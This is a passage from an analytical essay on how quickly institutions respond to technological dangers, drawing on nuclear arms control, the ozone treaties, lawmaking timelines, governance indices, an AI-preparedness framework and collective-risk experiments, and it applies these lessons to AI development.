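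### Cuba and a false alarm

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy's military chiefs wanted air strikes and then an invasion. They did not know that Soviet troops on the island already had short-range nuclear weapons, which the troops might have used against a landing. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead. His first inclination had been to bomb the sites, but the thirteen days of the crisis gave him time to reconsider.

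On 27 October Soviet forces shot down an American plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. The same day, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain wanted to arm the torpedo and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Witnesses disagreed about how close the crew came to using it. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would withdraw the missiles, after Kennedy had promised not to invade Cuba and had secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

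In September 1983, Soviet satellites falsely reported five missile launches from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. The satellites' sensors had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket exhaust. If Petrov had reported an attack, others would have looked for confirmation from radar before any launch. But they would have had only minutes to do so, at a time when the Soviet leadership seriously feared a surprise attack.

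### Treaties and the number of nuclear states

The Cuban crisis helped to produce the first important limits. In June 1963 Washington and Moscow agreed on a direct communications link. In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. More than 90 governments had signed by 12 September, when Kennedy urged the Senate to approve what he called a "small step towards peace" (American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference*, 1963). The treaty reduced radioactive fallout, but it was indeed a small step, because the two main powers moved their tests underground and carried out more after the treaty than before it.

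The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 was meant to limit the number of countries with nuclear weapons. The five that had tested one by then promised to negotiate towards disarmament and to share civilian nuclear technology, and the rest promised not to build weapons. In 1963, Kennedy had said he was haunted by the thought of ten nuclear powers by 1970, and could see 15, 20 or 25 in the 1970s (Gard, 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). Today there are nine nuclear powers. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan handed over the weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union.

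The nuclear record is probably the best evidence that partial measures can contain a dangerous technology for decades, but it is unclear how much of the credit belongs to the treaty. Many countries that could have built a bomb also had an American promise of protection, and making weapons-grade material was expensive. Bostrom's point about plutonium and enriched uranium also applies, because the treaty's inspectors have large plants and scarce materials to look for. Kennedy may also have been too pessimistic.

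From 1972, successive agreements limited American and Soviet arsenals. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and an estimated 12,187 in January 2026, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). The last of these agreements, New START, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each. It began to fail well before it ended, when inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to respect the limits.

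New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, the world's two largest, without binding limits for the first time in more than fifty years, as the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reported. Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year, but Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, which refused to take part. China now has about 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, though even 1,000 warheads would be only about a quarter of the American or Russian stockpile.

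Governments discussed nuclear weapons in the following months but did not agree on any limits. In May the four-week conference reviewing the NPT ended without an agreed document, for the third time in a row. Negotiators had already cut the draft's direct call for a successor to New START, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). In November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without giving a date, and announced no arms control talks, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported.

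The number of nuclear weapons available for use has started to grow again. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that military stockpiles rose by about 130 warheads in the year to January 2026, so far a small increase after an enormous fall. The loss of inspections and agreed limits matters more, because governments took decades to build them and each side must now guess more about what the other is doing. It shows that institutions that muddle through can also lose the progress they have made.

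### What 81 years without nuclear war can show

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, but this record is compatible with a surprisingly high risk. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would still have been 0.99^81, or about 44%.

| Annual risk of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
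| 2% | 19% |
| 5% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

The record is strong evidence against a constant risk of 10% a year and fairly strong evidence against 5%. It is only weak evidence for 0.1% over 1%, because a peaceful record is only about twice as likely at the lower risk. The difference between those two risks is still very large for anyone planning the next fifty years.

The absence of nuclear war so far is weaker evidence of low risk if a war would have killed the people who might now look back on it. Of 100 hypothetical worlds with a 1% annual risk of nuclear war, about 44 would reach 2026 without one. If such a war always killed everyone, anyone alive in 2026 would see a clean record whatever the risk had been, so the record would be no evidence of the level of risk.

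Most nuclear wars would probably leave survivors, so the real effect is smaller. Suppose a war halves the number of people alive in 2026. About 61% of the people across all the possible worlds would then see a clean record if the annual risk were 1%, and about 96% if it were 0.1%. This makes a clean record about 1.6 times as likely under the lower risk, down from 2.1 times. The calculation treats each of us as a random member of all those possible populations, and philosophers disagree about whether that is legitimate.

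A constant annual risk is also unrealistic, because much of the danger comes in crises. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen wrote that the president later put the odds of war over Cuba at between one in three and even. If they were one in three, those thirteen days were as dangerous as 40 years at 1% a year. But Kennedy was guessing, and near misses are ambiguous evidence. Petrov's decision can be read as evidence that people catch machines' mistakes, or that everyone's safety depended on who was on duty that night. The absence of nuclear war is consistent with both the view that deterrence made war very unlikely and the view that humanity was lucky.

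### The ozone layer

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy this ozone. The gases are so stable that they drift up unchanged until strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, gives it up in a second reaction and can then react with another ozone molecule, so one chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of them.

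Molina and Rowland had a theory and laboratory measurements, but nobody had yet observed a loss of ozone. Manufacturers said the evidence was too weak to justify controls. In 1978 the United States nevertheless banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans, and a few other countries did the same. World production dipped and then rose again in the 1980s, as industry found other uses for the chemicals. Revised models also predicted smaller losses of ozone, which made the talks somewhat less urgent. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, in which they agreed to cooperate on research but did not restrict anything.

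Two months later, British scientists reported that spring ozone levels over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. None of the models had predicted this. NASA's satellites had recorded the same low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors.

On 16 September 1987 two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol. They agreed to halve the production and use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, although scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the loss of ozone over Antarctica. Scientists proved it soon after, and in March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, then announced that it would stop making CFCs.

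The first version of the Montreal Protocol would not have saved the ozone layer, since chlorine would have continued to build up. But the treaty was easy to strengthen. Members could vote by a qualified majority to speed up cuts in chemicals already on the list, and the change then bound every member without a new round of ratification. In London in 1990, they agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996. In Kigali in 2016, they agreed to cut back the HFCs that had replaced CFCs, because HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. Every country has now joined the protocol. According to a 2022 United Nations assessment, ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic.

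Protecting the ozone layer did not require anyone to reorganise world government, so it is a real success for taking small steps and correcting them along the way. It is also the best single case against the insufficiency claim. MIRI thought it might be an example of policy-makers solving a global risk with surprising speed, though Sinick had summarised only the first hundred pages of one book about it and noted a debate over whether policy-makers had acted quickly enough.

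Several conditions made it easier than most global problems:

- A small number of companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest could expect to profit from selling replacements.
- Consumers gave up very little. A refrigerator with a different gas inside it still keeps food cold.
- Rich countries gained from acting even if others did not, because their own citizens would get skin cancer. The American Environmental Protection Agency calculated that the benefits of controls far outweighed the costs.
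- Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, so staying outside was unattractive.
- Scientists could check on everyone by sampling the air. When emissions of one banned CFC began to rise after 2012, they noticed, traced much of the increase to eastern China, and saw it fall again within a few years.
- No government could win a war with a secret stock of refrigerant.

Luck helped too. Bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, argued in his Nobel lecture that if the chemical industry had developed bromine compounds instead, a catastrophic ozone hole might have opened over the whole world in the 1970s, before chemists understood enough to explain it. The same institutions that succeeded in Montreal would then have had much less time to act.

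### Delays and disasters

The choice of dates for a response lag is partly a matter of judgement, so the table gives both an early, limited measure and a stronger one.

| Harm | Credible warning | First limited measure | Stronger measure | Lag to the stronger measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child labour in mills | 1784 | 1802 | 1833 | 49 years |
| Filthy towns | 1842 | 1848 | 1875 | 33 years |
| Nuclear arms race | 1944 | 1963 | 1972 | 28 years |
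| Loss of ozone | 1974 | 1978 | 1987 | 13 years |

The 1784 warning came from doctors in Manchester, who investigated a fever at a cotton mill and told magistrates that night work and long hours were harming the children there. For nuclear weapons, 1972 is a generous choice because the first American–Soviet agreement on arsenals, reached that year, capped only the number of missile launchers. Both sides then put more warheads on each missile, and the world total of warheads kept rising until about 1986.

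The lags get shorter down the table, but four examples are too few to show that institutions are learning, and the quickest response was to the problem with the cheapest solution. Comparing each lag with the time available is more informative. Bush and Conant estimated that the world had three or four years, but the first treaty limiting nuclear weapons tests took nineteen. In the meantime, people depended on deterrence, caution and luck. The thirteen-year delay over ozone was tolerable because the damage built up slowly, though CFCs stay in the air for decades and later generations will live with the Antarctic hole until the 2060s.

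Disasters shortened some of the delays. Cholera killed tens of thousands of people in Britain in 1831 and 1832, and Parliament passed the Public Health Act of 1848 as the disease approached again. In the summer of 1858, the stench of sewage in the Thames reached the Houses of Parliament, and members who had argued for years about London's drains approved the money for new sewers in less than three weeks. Fallout from the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and turned public opinion against testing. The 1963 test ban came ten months after the Cuban missile crisis.

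These events helped because people survived them and could see what had gone wrong. An all-out nuclear war would have been a much clearer warning than the Cuban missile crisis, but far fewer people would have been left to learn from it. Even a scare that people survive does not reliably lead to better control. Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed clearly what the bomb could do, yet the plan for international control failed sixteen months later.

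Governments were least likely to act before a disaster had happened. The clearest example of early action is the 1978 American ban on CFCs in spray cans, which came seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. Substitutes for some of these products, such as stick and roll-on deodorants, were already on sale.

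## Measurements of how fast and how well institutions act

Child labour, filthy towns, nuclear weapons and the ozone layer are famous cases partly because the delays in responding to them did harm. Government records of thousands of ordinary laws, rules and treaties allow a broader test of the pacing problem, the claim that technology changes faster than the law and regulation meant to govern it.

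Legal scholars who make this claim usually argue that technology is speeding up while legislatures, regulators and courts are as slow as ever, or getting slower. They expect some rules to go badly out of date and some new technologies to escape oversight. In 2008, opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, asked the European Court of Human Rights to stop it from starting because they feared it could destroy the earth. The court quickly refused to order a delay, and a spokesperson said a full ruling could take several years. The fears were baseless, but if they had been justified, only the quick decision could have come in time to prevent the harm.

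### The Collingridge dilemma

Faster institutions would not solve the whole problem, because they might only pass ill-informed laws sooner. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, pointed out that a technology is easiest to change while it is new, when nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time people know, firms and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

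Leaded petrol went through both stages. It went on sale in the United States in 1923, after engineers at General Motors found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery that made the compound. At a conference called by the Surgeon General the following May, several doctors warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. Few drivers depended on the fuel yet, but nobody could show that such small amounts of lead did harm. A government committee examined garage workers and drivers for some months, found no grounds for a ban and recommended further study. For the next four decades, industry paid for most of the research.

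By the 1970s the evidence against leaded fuel was much stronger, but companies had designed their refineries and engines around it. The American Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered the first cuts in 1973. Lead also ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were about to fit to reduce other pollution, which helped the EPA. The average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980. The United States banned leaded fuel for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Counting from the 1925 conference, the response lag was 48 years to the first American cuts, 71 to the American ban and 96 to the end of sales for cars worldwide.

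### How long a European law takes

Between 2019 and 2024, European Union laws took an average of 20 months to go from the European Commission's proposal to the final signatures, according to the European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*. This average combines very different procedures.

| EU laws, 2019–2024 | Average time |
|---|---|
| All laws | 20 months |
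| All laws except urgent ones | 24 months |
| Agreed at first reading | 17 months |
| Agreed at first reading, except urgent ones | 20 months |
| Agreed early in the second reading | 39 months |
| Urgent procedure | 1.7 months |

About 86% of the laws passed at first reading, meaning Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, agreed on the text without needing a second round. Nearly all the others were budget programmes that the Commission had proposed in 2018, and the 2019 election interrupted work on them.

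The same institutions can move much faster under the urgent procedure. Parliament had hardly used it before Britain's departure from the EU, then used it often during the COVID-19 pandemic. The law creating the EU's digital COVID certificate took three months, even though Parliament and the Council had to negotiate over it. So twenty months is the normal pace of a system in which many people have a right to object, and governments can go faster when nearly everyone agrees they must.

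The European Parliament acknowledged that this speed sometimes compromised full democratic scrutiny. The Commission also made 14 proposals between 2020 and 2023 under a treaty article that gives Parliament no role, up from a handful in the previous decade. If a technological transition felt like a permanent emergency, institutions might quickly make laws that few elected representatives had examined.

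These averages also leave out the slowest cases, because they cover only laws that passed. A 2016 proposal on coordinating social security between countries produced provisional deals in 2019 and 2021, but national governments rejected both, and it had still not passed in 2024. A law on the number of women on company boards passed only after the Council had blocked it for ten years. The averages also exclude the time between the first warning and the Commission's proposal, and the months or years between signature and the date a law applies. The EU's AI Act took about 38 months from proposal to signature, and most of its duties were to begin after that.

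### American rules and international treaties

To issue a major rule, an American federal agency normally has to publish a draft, invite comments, respond to the important ones, estimate costs and benefits, and send the rule to the White House for review. Opponents can then sue. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 rules in 2009 and found that they had taken about four years on average, with a range from about one year to nearly 14. In 2012 it reported that workplace safety standards issued between 1981 and 2010 had taken more than seven years on average.

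Treaties vary even more, partly because each one sets its own conditions for entering into force.

| Treaty | Formal talks began | Text adopted | In force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law of the Sea | 1973 | 1982 | 1994 | 21 years |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | 1986 | 1987 | 1989 | 2 years |
| Nuclear test ban (all tests) | 1994 | 1996 | Not in force | Over 30 years |
| Minamata Convention (mercury) | 2010 | 2013 | 2017 | 7 years |
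| High seas biodiversity | 2018 | 2023 | 2026 | 7 years |

The comprehensive test ban needs ratification by all 44 named countries, so any one of them can delay it, whereas the high seas treaty needed ratification by any 60 countries. A treaty can also influence governments before it becomes binding, and all five original nuclear powers had stopped test explosions by the time the test ban opened for signature. The date when talks began is partly a matter of judgment, since governments had discussed the high seas for more than a decade before 2018.

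By the lag formula, a technology that doubles in capability every year becomes about three times as capable while an average EU law passes, 16 times as capable during an American rulemaking that takes four years, and 128 times as capable during a treaty process that takes seven. The delay between the warning and the first draft adds to each of these periods.

### Whether institutions are getting slower

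European lawmaking slowed only slightly between 2014–2019 and 2019–2024. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) found that laws agreed at first reading took an average of 18 months in the earlier period and, excluding urgent files, 20 months in the later one. The earlier average includes urgent files, but there were only three, too few to change it much. With urgent files included, the later average was 17 months. Laws that went to a second reading took 39 months in both periods.

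Partial figures can mislead. Halfway through the later term, the European Parliament recorded an average of only 12 months for first readings, because so many of the laws finished by then were urgent and the slower ones had yet to be counted.

EU lawmakers have also changed how they reach agreement. The share of laws passed at first reading was 28% in 1999–2004 and later rose. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025) attributes the rise to trilogues, the meetings where negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle a text. An institution can therefore change its procedures without a new treaty, though trilogues leave fewer people in the decisive discussion.

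Evidence that US federal rulemaking has generally slowed is weak, although many American lawyers believe it has "ossified" as courts, Congress and presidents have added more steps. Jason and Susan Yackee studied thousands of federal rules from 1983 to 2006 and concluded in 2010 that the extra procedures did not usually stop agencies from acting in reasonable time. Their data could not include rules that officials never proposed because the process looked too hard. The five treaties in the table are too few to establish a trend, and the quickest and slowest began within ten years of each other.

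The pacing problem therefore doesn't need institutions to be slowing down, only technology to be speeding up.

### Scores for democracy, effectiveness and trust

The speed of a decision is a poor guide to its quality. Researchers have tried to measure the quality of institutions in several ways, each with its own weakness.

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, asks several thousand experts to rate features of government such as the fairness of elections and the independence of courts. Usually at least five experts answer each question about a country. Some are stricter than others, so V-Dem compares how they rate the same countries and invented examples, and uses a statistical model to adjust for the differences. V-Dem publishes a likely range with every score. Its 2025 report counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024, the first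 time in over twenty years that autocracies outnumbered democracies. Reclassifying two borderline autocracies as democracies would reverse the order. The longer decline in V-Dem's scores is better evidence of democratic decline than that count, though it still depends on experts' judgement.

In 2024, the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned whether democracy had declined worldwide. They used measures that require less judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. They suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic. V-Dem's researchers replied that modern rulers often weaken democracy in ways these measures miss. If a government takes over the television stations but keeps holding elections, Little and Meng's method may detect nothing for years.

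The World Bank's measure of government effectiveness covers public services, the civil service and how well officials make and carry out policy. The Bank combines business surveys, household surveys and ratings from risk consultants and other organisations, and gives more weight to sources that agree with one another. It also publishes margins of error. If one country scores 0.5 and another 0.7, each with a standard error of 0.2, the difference is too small to say confidently which government is more effective.

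For most of its history, this index also set the world average to zero every year. A country that improved as much as everyone else kept the same score, so the index could rank governments but not show whether they were becoming more capable overall. In 2010 its creators checked the underlying sources separately and found no consistent worldwide trend. Agreement between sources is weaker evidence than it looks, because consultants may read the same newspapers and each other's reports.

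In a 2023 survey of about 60,000 people in 30 countries by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), about 39% had high or moderately high trust in their national government, and 44% had low trust or none. Each country's sample was about 2,000 people, so even if it were perfectly random, chance alone could move that country's result by roughly two percentage points either way. In 2025, Viktor Valgarðsson and colleagues combined more than 3,000 surveys from 143 countries and estimated that, in democracies, trust in parliaments fell by about nine points between 1990 and 2019, while trust in the police rose by about 13.

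Trust matters because governments rely on cooperation, for instance when they ask people to take a new vaccine. But low trust may be an accurate judgement of a bad government, and high trust can leave officials' mistakes unchallenged. Nobody has shown what scores for trust, democracy or effectiveness a country needs to manage a transformative technology.

### Measuring the capacity to handle AI

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, tried to measure preparedness for AI more directly. They noted that developers judge a model's danger mainly by testing it, although the harm also depends on the society where it is used. For example, a system that helps people write malware is more dangerous in a country where hospitals rarely update their computers.

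Gandhi and colleagues borrowed from disaster research, which often separates three capacities. Coping capacity is the ability to absorb a shock and recover soon afterwards. Adaptive capacity is the ability to plan for future dangers and adjust to them. Transformative capacity is the ability to change the system itself, sometimes including its basic institutions. Gandhi and colleagues kept coping capacity separate, treated transformative capacity as part of adaptive capacity, and added vulnerability, the background conditions that make a society easier to harm.

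| Category | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services | Population health, hospital beds |
| Coping capacity | Incident response, security staff | Emergency services, stockpiled medicines |
| Adaptive capacity | Security standards, training of new specialists | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

This arrangement makes the indicators easier to organise, but it counts both training more security staff and rebuilding a country's institutions as adaptive capacity. The difference between the two matters for the insufficiency claim. The framework's examples of transformation are mostly new tools, such as AI that finds weaknesses in software, rather than a new distribution of power.

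Gandhi and colleagues applied the framework to Australia but did not attempt an overall score, because they had no definition of adequate resilience and no comparable data from other countries. The individual results were mixed. An international index placed Australia in its top group for cybersecurity, yet only 15% of government bodies met the required practices in 2024. Australia did not require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. It ranked second in the world on one biosecurity measure but scored just 50%, so a country can rank high and still be poorly prepared.

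Some indicators were also only loosely related to what they were meant to measure. The number of software developers using GitHub stood in for the number of security professionals. In one entry, the AI model Claude apparently assigned the grade of B− against a NATO standard. Even the firmest conclusions were only that Australia might benefit from better medical stockpiles, DNA screening, government cybersecurity and staff training.

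The framework does not yet cover loss of control over AI. Gandhi and colleagues considered adding it but thought the definitions were too undeveloped. The framework therefore leaves out one of the two ways a society could fail to cope, a lasting loss of people's control over their own affairs.

Companies can also raise or lower a society's capacity. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapts the framework to firms that deploy AI agents, which are systems that plan and use tools to carry out tasks. A firm adds to vulnerability when more people depend on its products. It adds to coping capacity if it gives customers ways to notice and stop a malfunction, and to adaptive capacity if it restricts use in critical areas or reports failures so others can learn from them. The paper applies these ideas to Microsoft's public documents, which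 are a reasonable place to start but describe a company's policies better than its behaviour during an emergency.

COVID-19 has been the one serious test of preparedness scores. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which also supplied much of the Australian data, ranked the United States first for pandemic preparedness. More than a million Americans then died of COVID-19. A 2023 analysis found that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths after adjusting for age and poor reporting. But the United States did much worse than its score implied, and stockpiles and plans help only if leaders use them and people cooperate.

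### Why the race is a misleading picture

The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, objected to the image of a race between law and technology because it treats each as a single thing whose progress can be measured. Many inventions need no new law. The electric can opener, for example, raised no legal questions that the manual one hadn't. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes mocked a justice of the peace who thought he couldn't decide a case about a butter churn because there was no law of churns.

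She found four legal problems that new technology does create:

- People may want a special law to ban, limit or encourage it, as with railway safety.
- They may not know how an old law applies. After in vitro fertilisation, a child's "mother" could mean the woman who supplied the egg or the woman who gave birth.
- An old law may cover too much or too little. American disability law did not clearly protect a healthy worker whose genes suggested a future illness.
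- The reason for a law may disappear. American radio law gave stations exclusive frequencies in 1927 because engineers then had no other way to prevent interference, but later equipment could share them.

These problems need different responses, so an average delay for "the law" mixes unlike cases. A ban on a dangerous experiment may be urgent, while an obsolete rule about radio may do little damage for years.

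Courts can often deal with uncertainty without waiting for a legislature. When businesses began to keep their records on computers, an old American rule of evidence could have kept printouts out of court because they weren't original records. Many courts changed the rule and admitted the printouts. Bennett Moses recommends that judges look to a law's purpose when its wording no longer fits. She also recommends that legislatures set broad goals and leave the details to expert agencies, which can usually revise a rule faster than a legislature can amend a law.

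Extending old rules can also cause confusion. When a divorcing couple in Tennessee fought over their frozen embryos, the trial judge treated the embryos as children and awarded them to the wife. An appeals court gave the couple joint control. The state's supreme court then decided that embryos were neither people nor property and weighed the couple's interests. In Illinois, judges treated railway lines as public highways in one case but not in another, and the railway won both times.

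A more serious limit is that most courts act only after someone has brought a case, often because harm has already happened. Judges can still settle disputes over embryos or business records at that point, but they could not put right an irreversible error.

### When it helps to wait

A law passed promptly can still work badly. In 1992 Congress responded quickly to digital copying, then done on digital tapes, by passing the Audio Home Recording Act to compensate copyright owners. The tapes turned out not to matter much, because most copying soon moved to the internet, where the act did little to compensate anyone.

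More general wording helps a law cover new inventions, but only up to a point. In Bennett Moses's example, a law requiring cars to stop within a certain distance is better than one requiring anti-lock brakes, because it allows other kinds of brakes. That rule would still exclude a future car that stopped slowly and bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit. A law telling everyone to preserve human life would cover every invention but give manufacturers almost no guidance.

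Whether it is better to wait before passing a law depends on how hard a mistaken law is to replace. Suppose a new product does 10 units of harm a year. A law passed now has a 50% chance of stopping the harm and a 50% chance of doing nothing, while a law passed after two years of study will certainly work. Waiting allows 20 units of harm. If a failed law would take ten years to replace, acting now allows 50 units on average, so waiting is better. If legislators could replace it after two years, acting now would allow only 10 units on average, so acting now would be better. If the harm might become irreversible during the two years of study, the later law could come too late to help.

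Collingridge drew a similar lesson from his dilemma and favoured decisions that are easy to reverse. Temporary laws and compulsory reviews help keep decisions reversible, as long as officials use them. They are less useful against a technology that can do permanent damage while the first version of the law is in force.

### The missing measurement

No dataset yet measures response lags relative to harm. A law that takes twenty months may be quick enough for a product whose dangers build up over decades but too late for an accident that unfolds in a week. The useful figure would be the response lag divided by the time between the first credible warning and the point where the damage becomes too great to repair. A ratio below one would mean the response came in time, provided it worked.

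The first nuclear test treaty came 19 years after Bush and Conant warned of an arms race. They had estimated that one side would keep its lead for three or four years. Using that estimate as the time available to act gives a ratio of about five or six. But the world survived, which shows how uncertain the denominator is, since nobody could say when a war would become likely.

Researchers could build such a dataset by recording, for many technologies, when a credible warning appeared, how quickly the harm grew and when a measure began to reduce it. They would need to include false alarms, because a government that ignores a baseless warning has not failed. They would also need to judge each warning by what people knew at the time, which is difficult after learning which warnings came true. Even then, they could measure the time available only for technologies whose harms had already appeared,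 and would have to forecast it for those still in development.

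## Experiments and simulated crises

Nobody can rerun a past case to see whether governments would have done better with a clearer warning or a stronger treaty. In a laboratory, researchers can change one condition at a time and compare the results, though usually only with volunteers playing for small sums. War games put better-informed people into something closer to a real crisis, but the designers have to invent how the world responds to each decision.

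### Paying to avoid a shared loss

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld et al., 2008) tested whether groups of six students would pay to avoid a disaster that would hurt all of them. Each player started with €40. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account and then saw what the others had given. Nobody got this money back. If the account held at least €120 at the end, the players kept whatever they had left. If it held less, they lost their remaining money with a probability they knew from the start.

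The target came to €20 per player, half of the starting money. The table compares what a player would keep if everyone paid that share with what a player could expect to keep if nobody paid.

| Risk of loss if the group missed the target | Groups that reached it | Kept if everyone paid €20 | Expected if nobody paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

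At a 10% risk, missing the target was the right choice for groups that cared only about money. Groups still paid in more than half of the target on average, which lost them money and gave them no protection. The failures at 90% are more worrying, because everyone stood to keep five times as much if the group succeeded, and the five groups that failed came close to the target. A player who expects the others to make up a shortfall can save money by giving less, but the group fails if too many players think this way.

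The experiment shows that people respond to the size of a risk, but with ten groups at each level of risk, it gives only a rough idea of how often they succeed. Five successes out of ten could plausibly come from a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. A 10% risk of losing the €40 may be worth taking, because the loss leaves a student about as rich as before the experiment. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a 10% risk of a catastrophe that nobody can recover from.

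Later experiments let players talk, which usually helps. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected, even when the players came from different cultures. Cooperative players became less likely to give up when the group fell behind. Determined free riders, who let others pay, did not change their behaviour.

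### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to pay. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied what happens when people don't. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

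In some groups, a spinning wheel determined the size of the loss, between €10 and €20, after everyone had paid. In others, it determined how many chips the group had needed, between 100 and 200. Some groups faced both kinds of uncertainty.

| What was uncertain | Average target proposed | Total pledged | Total bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
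| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Chips needed | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not harm cooperation, but uncertainty about the number of chips needed ruined it, because it changed what each player gained by buying. If a group needs exactly 150 chips and the other nine players have bought 135, the last player can prevent a €15 loss by spending €6. If the group might need anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each player. Every chip also pays each player 5 cents, so a €1 chip returns 20 cents to its buyer and €2 to the whole group. Each player therefore does better by leaving the €1 chips to the others, even though the group gains if everyone buys them.

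Under this uncertainty, the students bought some chips, although pure self-interest predicts that they would buy none. More than a third bought exactly ten, which was all the cheap chips available to each student. If everyone bought ten, the total would be 100, and disaster would still be certain or nearly certain. Each student would have ended with €30 if everyone had bought all 20 chips, but on average they ended with at most about €19.

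Students were also less likely to keep their pledges when they didn't know how many chips they needed. When they knew the number, 98% bought at least as many as they had pledged. When only the number needed was uncertain, 82% bought fewer. According to the follow-up questionnaire, students proposed targets partly to persuade others to give. Barrett and Dannenberg saw the same pattern in the 2009 Copenhagen climate accord, where governments agreed to limit warming to 2°C but pledged cuts far too small to achieve it.

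Reducing uncertainty can restore cooperation if the reduction is large enough. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would succeed if the range of possible thresholds was narrower than a certain width and fail if it was wider. Their results strongly supported this. At the prices in the 2012 game, that width is about 16 chips, because at that range each extra chip reduces its buyer's expected loss by enough to be worth €1. Cutting the uncertainty from 100 chips to 50 would therefore not change what a selfish player does.

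The result is discouraging for AI, since nobody knows how capable a system would have to be before people lost control of it. If developers believed that the danger began at one precise level, each would have a strong reason to stop before reaching it. If it might begin anywhere within a wide range, a developer that stops early gives up all the benefits of continuing but makes everyone only slightly safer. Better measurements of dangerous capabilities might help, but the experiments suggest that a modest improvement could leave developers' incentives unchanged.

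Even so, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain danger threshold than when they face none. The evidence is less settled for the more realistic case in which people don't know the odds either. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* cites some experiments in which completely unknown odds made things worse and others that found no significant difference.

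### Leaving something for the next players

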